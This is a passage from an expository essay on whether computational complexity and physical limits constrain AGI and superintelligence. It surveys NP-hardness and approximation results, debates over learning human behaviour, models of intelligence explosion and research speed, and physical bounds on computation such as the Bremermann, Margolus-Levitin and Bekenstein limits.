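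Aaronson's argument most relevant to the AGI debate concerns compression. If a machine could solve NP-complete problems quickly, it could find the smallest circuit that reproduces a table of stock prices, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. People often understand data by finding a short description of it, and a good description helps them predict what comes next. A machine that could always find the shortest efficient description might make a fortune on the stock market or write a new Shakespeare play. The NP Hardness Assumption implies that no intelligence will ever be able to find such descriptions quickly in every case. But as Aaronson reports, the researcher Eric Baum regards the human mind as largely a collection of shortcuts for finding short descriptions. An AGI with better shortcuts could be useful even without a general method.

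### How good an approximation can be

Part of Walsh's claim that heuristics have fundamental limits has been proved. The clearest example is the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible in a 3-SAT instance where each condition mentions exactly three different variables. Setting every variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, because a condition such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false" fails for only one of the eight combinations of values. A simple method guarantees at least this fraction. It sets one variable at a time, choosing the value that leaves the higher average number of satisfied conditions over all ways of setting the rest.

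In 2001 Johan Håstad published a proof that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even on formulas for which some assignment meets every condition. A guarantee of 88 per cent would be enough to solve every problem in NP quickly. The proof uses a reduction that creates a gap:

- If the original problem has a solution, some assignment meets all the conditions in the new formula.
- If the original problem has no solution, no assignment meets more than a tiny amount over 7/8 of them.

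Someone with a fast method that guaranteed 88 per cent could run it on the new formula and count the satisfied conditions. A count of 88 per cent or more would mean the original problem has a solution, and a lower count would mean it has none. So unless P equals NP, no superintelligence can have a fast method that guarantees a better result on this problem than coin tosses achieve on average.

Other NP-hard problems are much more forgiving. Consider the bag with a weight limit, with 100 items to choose from, each light enough to fit on its own. There are about 10^30 possible selections, but a computer can quickly get within 1 per cent of the best value:

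1. Divide the value of the most valuable item by 10,000, and use the result as the unit of value. Round every item's value down to a whole number of units. The total value of all the items is now at most a million units.
2. Go through the items one by one and keep a table. For each possible total value, the table records the lightest selection found so far that reaches it.
3. When all the items are in the table, take the highest total value whose selection is within the weight limit.

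The table takes about 100 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Rounding loses less than one unit per item, so it loses less than 100 units in total, which is 1 per cent of the most valuable item's value. The best selection is worth at least as much as that item, so the loss is less than 1 per cent of the best selection's value. A unit ten times smaller reduces the limit to 0.1 per cent and takes about ten times as many steps.

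How well a fast method can do sometimes depends on small details of the problem. Sanjeev Arora showed in the 1990s that for delivery tours on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can come as close to the shortest tour as anyone likes, though the work increases steeply with the accuracy. If the distances can be any numbers, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a tour at most a thousand times as long as the shortest. To see why, suppose someone wants to know whether a round trip can visit every city exactly once using only certain roads, which is an NP-complete problem. They can give those roads a length of 1 and every other connection an enormous length. A tour at most a thousand times as long as the shortest would then show whether the round trip exists.

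| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee on every instance | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Most valuable items in a bag | As close to the best as one likes | The exact best |
| Shortest tour on a flat map | As close to the best as one likes | The exact best |
| Most conditions met, three variables in each | 7/8 of the conditions | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Shortest tour with arbitrary distances | No fixed factor known | Any fixed factor |
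| Largest clique | No fixed factor known | Any fixed factor |

Walsh is therefore right that, if P and NP differ, some classes of problems are hard to solve even approximately. But these results concern guarantees for every instance. A heuristic may still satisfy 99 per cent of the conditions in most of the formulas that engineers write.

### Problems built to have no usable structure

Some problems seem to be hard in nearly every instance. Cryptographers depend on such problems, because a code that is hard to break only in rare cases is useless. Their basic tool is the one-way function, which is easy to compute. But given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output.

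Multiplication is a familiar candidate. A person picks two large primes at random and publishes their product, and an attacker has to recover the primes. The person knows the answer only because they started from it. As Aaronson explains, the school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n^2 steps, while the fastest known factoring method takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of n. (A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would factor much faster, so cryptographers also use other candidates.) An AGI using heuristics would have to exploit some regularity in the product, and these puzzles are designed so that nobody can find a regularity that helps enough.

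Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, P and NP must differ, but P and NP could differ even without them, because the hard instances of NP-complete problems might almost never come up in practice. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) contains a result about problems made of randomly chosen conditions. The usual kind of reduction cannot derive their hardness from that of an NP-hard problem unless a large family of complexity classes is much simpler than theorists believe. The claim that typical instances are hard therefore needs separate evidence.

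One-way functions also limit what a machine can learn. Håstad and three colleagues proved in 1999 that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string in which no efficient algorithm can find a pattern. An AGI that saw only the string could not predict the next digit much better than by guessing, even though a short program produced the string. If part of nature worked this way, no machine, however intelligent, could find the underlying rule from the data in a reasonable time. The success of physics shows that large parts of nature are not like this.

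### Chaotic systems and long forecasts

Planning often requires prediction, and in chaotic systems small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. A simple example is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary notation, each step moves the digits one place to the left and discards the first. The first digit after 20 steps is therefore the 21st digit of the starting number. Forecasting one step further requires another binary digit of the starting number, which means measuring it twice as precisely.

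The weather is a chaotic system. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. To forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, meteorologists would need measurements about 1,000 times more precise. To forecast 60 days further ahead, they would need about a billion times more precision. A superintelligence with better instruments could forecast further than people can, but every additional 20 days would still require measurements about 1,000 times more precise.

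This difficulty is different from NP-hardness. A computer can easily handle 30 more binary digits, so the calculation in the doubling example still takes little computing power. But the precision of the measurement must grow exponentially, and more computing power can't supply that. In a weather model, the calculation also takes more computing power, because finer data need a finer grid. Halving both the time step and the distance between grid points in all three directions multiplies the work by 16.

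Chaos rules out plans that depend on the exact state of a system far in the future. It matters less to a planner who can react along the way. A pilot can't forecast every gust between London and New York, but can still land on the right runway by correcting the course. Averages can also be predictable when details are not, which is why a forecaster can be confident that January in London will be colder than July.

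### The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that building an AGI is itself an impossibly hard search. Engineers who train an AI search for a program that behaves suitably among all the programs that fit in the computer's memory. The researchers claim to have proved that finding a human-like program from data is intractable, even under ideal conditions.

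They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour from a finite set B. For each situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might display. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, at most K bits long, such that

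Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random from B would do so. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some constant d. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success meets the same kind of lower limit.

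The proof compares her task with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that pair a string x with a single bit y, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits predicts y perfectly from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues rely on this work for the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance. They then argue by contradiction:

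1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as the situation and y as the human behaviour.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so Dr. Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

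Hirahara's reductions use random choices, so the conclusion depends on the unproved assumption, which most complexity theorists would accept, that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues argue from the theorem that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building human-like cognition piece by piece cannot help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable.

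Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the error is treating Perfect-vs-Chance examples as human behaviour. Those examples can come from any source that a fast program can sample, including a cryptographic function designed to hide its pattern. A method could fail on them and still learn human behaviour, which is all Dr. Ingenia needs. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, and researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are not learnable.

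Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even apply to learning whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete, when the formula might be easy because it has only two variables in each condition.

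The formal definition has another weakness that supports this reply. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to produce something a person might do slightly more often than random choice would. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would meet this standard for human conversation, because people might say that in many situations, while a random string of bits is almost always gibberish. So the task as defined is easy for real human behaviour, and its hardness comes from sources of data that don't resemble people.

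Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people sometimes carry out complicated algorithms, including encryption. A learner could not predict the encrypted messages of someone with a secret random key. But as Guerzhoy notes, predicting them would not be a natural or interesting thing to ask of an AI, and learning might become easier if the examples included the person's intermediate steps. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. The design of image-recognition networks, for example, suits natural images. Some other design might suit human behaviour, even if a blind search through all programs would be hopeless.

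Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the related idea that an efficient program that converses like a person might exist but take exponential resources to find. Evolution did find human brains in about four billion years without examining every possible brain. Aaronson notes that complexity theorists are nowhere near able to calculate whether that is a reasonable time for such a search.

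## The view that the limits leave room for far more than human ability

Someone can accept that no machine will ever list every candidate in a large search space, or quickly guarantee the best answer to every NP-hard problem, and still expect an AGI to become far more capable than people. The essayist Gwern Branwen, usually known as Gwern, gives the most detailed case for this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Gwern's main opponent is the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that machine intelligence could not run away because most interesting problems get much harder as they get larger. Gwern fills in the steps that lead from hard problems to weak machines:

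1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard in the technical sense, for example NP-hard.
2. Any agent can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So each AI will have only small effects, and so will all AIs together.

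Gwern agrees that the conclusion would follow, but thinks each of the first five steps is questionable or false. If even one fails, hardness gives no reason to expect machines to be weak, though that alone wouldn't show that they will be powerful.

### Ways around a hard problem

Hardness results mostly concern the worst instances, which a machine may seldom meet. One of Gwern's examples is Quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order. It picks one item, divides the others into those that come before it and those that come after, and then does the same with each part. Sorting a million names usually takes about 25 million comparisons, but it takes about 500 billion if Quicksort always picks the item that belongs first or last. Programmers often prefer Quicksort to a rival method with a much better worst case, because it tends to be faster on the lists they have. The exception is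 when the list comes from an opponent, who can supply a bad one.

A machine can also accept a nearly optimal answer. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. On a 10,000-kilometre journey, that error would be less than 5 kilometres. Finding the shortest route can take an enormous amount of computation, and few travellers would need the extra precision.

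Growth rates leave out constant factors, such as how long each step takes on a particular machine. The computer scientist Donald Knuth compared several methods for joining a set of points with the least total length of line. He expected the fastest to be a sophisticated method that examined much of the data only half as often as the others. But it ran two to three times slower than a much older method, partly because it made poor use of the computer's fast memory.

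A constant-factor speed advantage also lets one agent solve larger problems than another that uses the same method. Suppose a machine works a million times faster than a person. In the same time, it can handle a problem 1,000 times larger if the number of steps grows as n^2, but only about 20 more yes/no choices if the number grows as 2^n. Gwern suggests that better hardware and code could double the size of a solvable problem or multiply it by ten. This is plausible for methods whose number of steps grows slowly, but not for an exhaustive search of a space that is already large.

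Often the best response to a hard problem is to replace it with an easier one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way by sight, so engineers put barcodes on the floor and the robot reads its position from them. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson, John von Neumann planned around 1950 to predict the stable processes in the weather and control the unstable ones, which would reduce the need for long forecasts of a chaotic system. Nobody has managed this with the weather, but a thermostat makes it less necessary to predict a room's temperature by controlling it.

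Spies also work around hard computational problems. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency describe bugs planted in computers on their way to customers, taps on private cables between data centres, and weaknesses secretly added to security software. None of these requires a faster way to factor large numbers. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the things that matter least to a system's security.

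An agent can also obtain more computing power, whereas Naam's calculations hold it fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold each year. If this continued, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Savings this large barely extend an exhaustive search, but they matter much more to someone who wants to run many copies of a system that already works.

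### Small advantages and many copies

A machine only slightly better than its rivals might still gain a lot. If a delivery company earns $3 of profit on every $100 of sales, using better planning to cut its costs by 1 per cent raises its profit by almost a third. It can then lower its prices until competitors lose money.

Small advantages also accumulate over many actions. If a plan has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed in about 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, the success rate is about 90 per cent. Gwern makes a similar calculation for chess, using the 2016 rating of the program Komodo and the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. Komodo would score about 94 per cent in single games and, if there were no draws, would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

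These replies are strongest where there is competition or where errors build up. They give less reason to expect large gains from, for example, a slightly more accurate weather forecast, which is worth about the same whether or not anyone else has a better one.

Software can also be copied, an advantage that doesn't depend on solving larger problems. A person needs fifteen years or more of training to become a world-class Go player, while a copy of a program that plays as well needs no further training. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that together they would amount to superintelligence, but leave open how many kinds of problem such a group could divide among its members. Checking a million pages for errors is easy to divide, but other work has to be done in order.

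### The argument from the human case

Brains provide a simple test of any claim about what finite computing power rules out:

1. Human brains are finite physical systems, so the limits on physical computation apply to them as well.
2. Human brains have human-level intelligence.
3. Therefore these limits don't prevent a physical system from having human-level intelligence.

People who think that brains can do more than Turing machines will deny that this tells us anything about AI, but their objection is not about the size of search spaces. Nobody has shown that people can quickly solve NP-complete problems in general. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson says that robots could take over the world without this ability, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

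The second part of the argument is that nothing shows people to be near the limit of possible ability. Comparisons between species suggest that earlier animals were far below it. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Even if each added neuron contributed less than the one before, as Gwern supposes, the result was a species that remade the Earth's surface and went to the Moon. The human brain also isn't at the limit of what biology can build, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, although they need many of them to run a very large body.

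Machines also avoid some constraints that apply to every animal. According to Genewein and colleagues, a digital mind can take in several books within seconds, hold far more in working memory than a person, and pass on what it has learned to its copies without loss. More computing power increases all of these advantages. There is direct evidence in at least one domain that experts fall well short of the best possible performance. Professional Go players lose about 1.2 per cent of their chance of winning with an average move, by a stronger program's estimate.

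Gwern ends with a parable about two roundworms, each with 302 neurons, who discuss whether much more intelligent creatures could exist. The sceptical worm argues that finding the best path through a maze is exponentially difficult, so a creature with 1,000 neurons would gain almost nothing for the extra food it needed. A week later, builders flatten the worms' compost heap to put up houses. Although the worm was right about mazes, other creatures could still be far more powerful than worms.

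None of this shows how far machines could surpass people. The parable exposes a bad argument, but the argument's conclusion could still be true. The comparison between cats and people doesn't establish that another hundredfold increase in size would bring a similar leap. The room for improvement also varies between tasks. An attentive adult can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better against a perfect opponent. In medicine and engineering, nobody knows the best result that any method could achieve, so the room for improvement is unknown.

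### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses games to explain what an upper limit on intelligence might look like. In a world containing only noughts and crosses, players could reach the highest possible intelligence and stay there. In a world of chess, a perfect strategy exists, but players could only get closer to it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. He adds that it is easy to invent a game that no computer could play perfectly, even if it were made from all the matter within reach.

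For the real world, Hutter uses a scale from 0 to 1 that measures an agent's average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI, his ideal but uncomputable agent, has the highest score by definition. So intelligence on this scale has an upper bound that machines can approach but not reach.

Putting intelligence on a bounded scale doesn't determine how much the last improvements matter. In the chess world, if a perfect player scores 1, replacing each score I with 1/(1−I) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new scores grow without limit as play approaches perfection. Hutter considers the original scale more natural for chess, because a player at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one. But he adds that in a society of nearly ideal agents, a tiny difference in score might decide which survive.

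Hutter sees no good argument that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals. He doubts that they are, but "cannot rule it out either." If they are, machines might be faster and have more information, but people could still follow the machines' reasoning by replaying it slowly. Even then, speed alone could matter a great deal, since a machine that did ten years of ordinary thinking in a week would be hard to compete with.

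Fourteen years later, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues judged it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They also stressed that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Even AIXI has to learn about its environment and makes mistakes as it does. No other agent does better than AIXI on average across all computable environments, but another agent can do better in a particular one. An ideal reasoner will predict a fair coin toss correctly only half the time. If the existing data fit two theories equally well, it needs a new observation to choose between them, however hard it thinks.

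### What the known limits can predict

Besides the limits of computation and physics, Genewein and colleagues list practical ones, such as the time it takes to move matter and run experiments, and the imprecision of measurements. They say these limits seldom determine whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing people care about, such as curing ageing or restoring the climate of 1800.

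To rule out such an ability through complexity theory, someone would have to show that the task is hard and that no good approximation is feasible. Håstad's theorem about 3-SAT is such a result, but it concerns guarantees that hold for every formula. There is no comparable theorem about curing ageing, and it isn't clear how anyone would state one.

Genewein and colleagues suspect that theory may never provide many such answers. They compare the problem with data compression. A short program can often reproduce a file imperfectly, but in general the only way to find out how good the reproduction can be for a program of a given length is to run the programs, starting with the shortest. If many practical problems are like this, researchers will learn how good an approximation can be only by finding it. For most real tasks, neither optimists nor pessimists can prove in advance whether a good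 shortcut exists.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

A more promising objection is that intelligence becomes harder to increase as it grows. Naam illustrates this by supposing that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. By his calculation, a machine twice as intelligent as its whole design team could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the machine could do better by copying itself.

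Naam's later version of the model makes more sense. It measures intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and it assumes that a team at level 1 can build a machine at level 2. If the work again grows with the square of the level, and every designer has the same time and hardware, the model works out like this:

1. The machine at level 2 does twice as much work as the team, so it can build a successor at level 2√2, or about 2.8.
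2. That successor can build a machine at about 3.4, which can build one at about 3.7.
3. Later machines get ever closer to level 4 but never pass it.

Naam is right that there is no runaway growth here, but the machines end up almost four times as capable as the entire team that started the process. Doubling the hardware raises the ceiling on their ability from 4 to 8. If the difficulty grows exponentially instead, as e^x for level x, the ceiling is about 3.1, and ten times as much hardware raises it to only about 6.1. Nobody has measured which curve is closer to the truth, or whether one number can represent research ability.

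Walsh makes the related point that a machine might improve itself endlessly while its total improvement stays below some bound. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that diminishing gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Both are correct about the mathematics. If each gain is half the previous one, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. Yampolskiy's series eventually passes every number, but it needs more than 270 million terms to pass 20. So improvement can have no upper bound and still make hardly any progress in the time available.

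Yampolskiy has better replies to some of Walsh's other arguments. He accepts that physical limits exist but says they may be too far away for anyone to notice while machines improve. He also points out that a superintelligence need not solve undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. His suggestion that new kinds of computer could avoid the limits of complexity is weaker, because it relies partly on machines more powerful than Turing machines, which nobody knows how to build. Two years earlier, he had argued that progress on some hard problems would come only from extra hardware, not higher intelligence. That argument underestimates better heuristics, which can improve an answer on the same computer.

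The history of technology offers some evidence of diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 economic study which found that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, the same money will pay for 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year. This assumes that AI can do the research and that extra researchers are nearly as useful as the first ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a standard economic model in which they are not, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

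Genewein and colleagues consider seven frictions that might slow progress from AGI to superintelligence, and they regard the importance of each as an open question.

| Source of friction | How it might slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good material for training runs short | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
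| Current methods | Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Research | New ideas become harder to find | More and better artificial researchers |
| Concepts | Systems trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Direct interaction with the world, or large groups of systems |
| Evaluation | People can't reliably score work far above their own level | AI that helps to create and check tests |
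| Politics | Accidents or public opposition lead to deliberate limits | Economic and military competition |

Few of these have much to do with the number of candidates in a search space. The growing difficulty of research comes closest, since researchers may have to search through more ideas to find a good one.

### Waiting for experiments

Some scientific ideas take years to test, however clever the scientist is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses this fact to argue against very fast takeoffs, in which a new superintelligence gains overwhelming power within days or weeks. Luuk argues that if gaining such power requires new physical technology, the machine will have to wait for experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but detected it only in 2012.

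Luuk represents research as a series of tests, each of which takes the same time whoever chooses it. A fraction r of the untested ideas are productive. With probability β, the researcher picks the best productive idea, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that the next test is productive is therefore

β + (1 − β)r.

The table compares an ordinary researcher, with β = 0.1, and a superintelligent one, with β = 0.9.

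| Share of ideas that are productive | Ordinary researcher's chance per test | Superintelligence's chance per test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | About 10% | About 90% | Almost 9 times |

Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but the speed-up never exceeds the ratio of the two values of β, which is 9 here. In Luuk's simulations, slow tests also set a minimum time for the project. Even a perfect chooser, with β = 1, needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 units when each test took one.

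The limit of 9 follows from the numbers chosen for the two researchers, so it can't show how far a superintelligence would surpass people. If the ordinary researcher had β = 0.001, the limit would be 900. Even a ninefold speed-up would be impressive, since it would fit 90 years of research into 10. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation is not an empirical model of real AI systems, and that it leaves out discovery by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results.

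In the model, a more intelligent researcher only makes better choices about what to test, but a real one might also design better experiments. Suppose a disease has 1,024 possible explanations and exactly one is true. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 experiments. If each experiment could eliminate half of the remaining explanations, ten would be enough. Automated laboratories could run many tests at once, and accurate simulations could replace some of them. But if doctors want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, they may have to wait that long for a reliable answer.

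Genewein and colleagues also take the difficulty seriously. They doubt that a present-day model trained only on writings from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. They expect even very fast artificial researchers to spend time waiting for results, especially from physical experiments. Mathematics is the clearest exception, and much software is another, because a computer can check a proof or run a program without a physical experiment.

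Waiting times also affect how quickly AI could improve itself. Ord calls the time from one round of improvement to the next the "generation time", and proves that ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. He considers it highly unlikely to shrink that far. Growth could still be extremely fast. For example, if each round took six months and doubled a machine's ability, the machine would be about a million times more capable after ten years, or 20 rounds.

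## Physical bounds on speed, memory and heat

All three views assume that a real machine has a finite computing budget, meaning the total number of elementary operations it can perform. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to calculate physical limits on this budget that no future invention could break, using little more than constants of nature such as the speed of light. Some of their results are theorems, while others depend on assumptions that later work has weakened.

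### Bremermann's limit on speed

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. The argument has four steps:

1. A machine must represent information physically, for example by whether or not a particle occupies a certain energy level. Each such marker holds one bit.
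2. A machine of mass m contains at most the energy mc^2, where c is the speed of light.
3. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a measurement that lasts for a time t cannot distinguish energies that are closer together than h/t, where h is Planck's constant.
4. The machine can therefore divide its energy among at most mc^2 × t/h markers, so it processes at most mc^2/h bits per second.

For one kilogram, this gives about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second, which Bremermann rounded up. The mass has to include the power supply. "Processing" means sending bits between parts of the machine. The limit is the same for serial and parallel machines.

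Bremermann had search in mind, and concluded that faster computers alone would not overcome the difficulties in theorem proving and pattern recognition.

The third step of the argument is the weak one. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd noted that critics had accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown in 1961 that a quick measurement of energy can be accurate. The principle limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy has standard deviation ΔE needs at least a time h/(4ΔE) to reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can always tell apart from the first.

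### The Margolus-Levitin theorem

A limit based on the spread says nothing about a machine with a given average energy, because the spread can be as large as one likes. In 1998, Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed this gap. They proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time h/4E to move to a distinguishable state. The proof is short:

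1. A quantum state combines several energies E_n, and a measurement would find each of them with some probability p_n. Over a time t, each component turns through an angle θ_n = 2πE_n t/h.
2. Two sums measure the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t. They are the average of cos θ_n and the average of sin θ_n, weighted by the probabilities. If the two states are perfectly distinguishable, both averages are zero.
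3. For every x from zero upwards, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting in the angles and averaging gives: average of cos θ_n ≥ 1 − 4Et/h − (2/π) × average of sin θ_n.
4. With both averages at zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

One joule allows at most 4/h, or about 6 × 10^33, transitions per second. A system can reach this rate only by switching back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that a long sequence of different states runs at half this rate, about 3 × 10^33 transitions per second for each joule. They assumed an isolated system with separate energy levels.

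Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total. If two processors share the energy equally, each runs at half the speed.

If all the energy in a kilogram of matter were available, the theorem would allow 5.4 × 10^50 transitions per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. This limits computing speed only if each logical operation takes the machine to a distinguishable state. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, assume it does, because only such states can be told apart without error. The assumption fits a simple operation like flipping a bit from 0 to 1, and Lloyd pointed out that small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the energy in each operation allows.

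### Fast computation with little energy

The assumption is false in general. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum system that performs any number of operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states. It works as follows:

1. Take a quantum program with G operations and add a clock that counts how many of them the machine has performed.
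2. Arrange the forces so that the clock's hand moves like a particle along a row of positions. Each step forward performs the next operation, and each step back undoes one.
3. Add about G positions before the program and G after it where nothing happens.
4. Quantum mechanics allows the hand to be spread over many positions at once. Start it spread over the whole first stretch and moving forward.
5. When the hand has moved completely into the last stretch, the machine has performed the whole program.

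The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how often a system can move to a new distinguishable state, but in Jordan's machine the number of operations for each such state grows with G. Similarly, a train reaches entirely new track each time it moves forward by its own length, and a longer train passes more sleepers in doing so. The sleepers correspond to operations, and each stretch of entirely new track corresponds to a new distinguishable state.

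The order of the operations never changes, even though the time of each one is very uncertain, because the uncertainties are linked. Jordan allowed extra room because the hand spreads out further as it moves. In one example with 2G idle positions at each end, the program is complete with a probability of at least 88 per cent.

In Jordan's basic design, speed falls in proportion to 1/G and energy in proportion to 1/G^2, so the number of operations per second for each joule has no upper limit, although the machine gets slower. A second design keeps the speed constant as the spread of energy shrinks. Making either design arbitrarily fast would require arbitrarily strong forces between its parts. Jordan left open whether another machine could be arbitrarily fast with forces of limited strength, and whether these designs could survive noise and imperfect parts.

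Jordan concluded that energy alone doesn't limit the speed of computation, and that a limit requires further assumptions, such as how closely parts can be packed and how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports this conclusion without objection, but *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still derives a cap on the total number of logical operations from the theorem. The cap is a reasonable estimate for quantum computers that use a separate burst of energy for each operation, but nobody has proved it for every possible machine.

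Jordan's extra assumptions still produce a finite limit. If no part can be smaller than an atom, and neighbouring atoms are about 10^(-10) metres apart, light takes about 3 × 10^(-19) seconds to cross that gap, so no pair can complete more than about 3 × 10^18 joint operations per second. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atoms, so its limit is around 10^43 operations per second. This is ten million times lower than the Margolus-Levitin figure, and it doesn't depend on energy. A machine with parts much smaller than atoms could exceed this limit, if one could be built.

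### How much a machine can remember

A system with W distinguishable states can store log2(W) bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so its memory is at most S/(k ln 2) bits. *Limitations on Quantum Information from Black Hole Physics* makes the same link between entropy and storage. The maximum memory of a given amount of matter therefore depends on how much entropy it can have.

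The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a general answer by considering what happens when something falls into a black hole:

1. An object that falls in takes its entropy with it, so the entropy outside goes down.
2. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy never decreases, so the black hole must gain at least as much entropy as the object had.
3. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and the least amount by which the area must grow depends on the object's energy E and radius R.
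4. The object's entropy therefore cannot exceed 2πkRE/(ħc), where ħ is h/2π.

Dividing the entropy bound by k ln 2 gives a maximum of 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. The argument assumes that the second law applies to black holes and that the object's own gravity is weak.

If the mass can be anything, the surface area alone limits how many bits a sphere can store. Jordan puts this limit at roughly 10^69 bits per square metre, so a one-litre sphere could hold more than 10^67 bits. To reach the limit, however, the sphere would have to be a black hole with about seven times the mass of the Earth.

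A kilogram of matter in a litre can't come close to Bekenstein's bound. Lloyd estimated its real maximum by imagining that all the mass had turned into radiation, which then filled the litre as randomly as possible. The entropy of this radiation is

S = (4/3) k (π^2 rV/30ħ^3c^3)^(1/4) E^(3/4),

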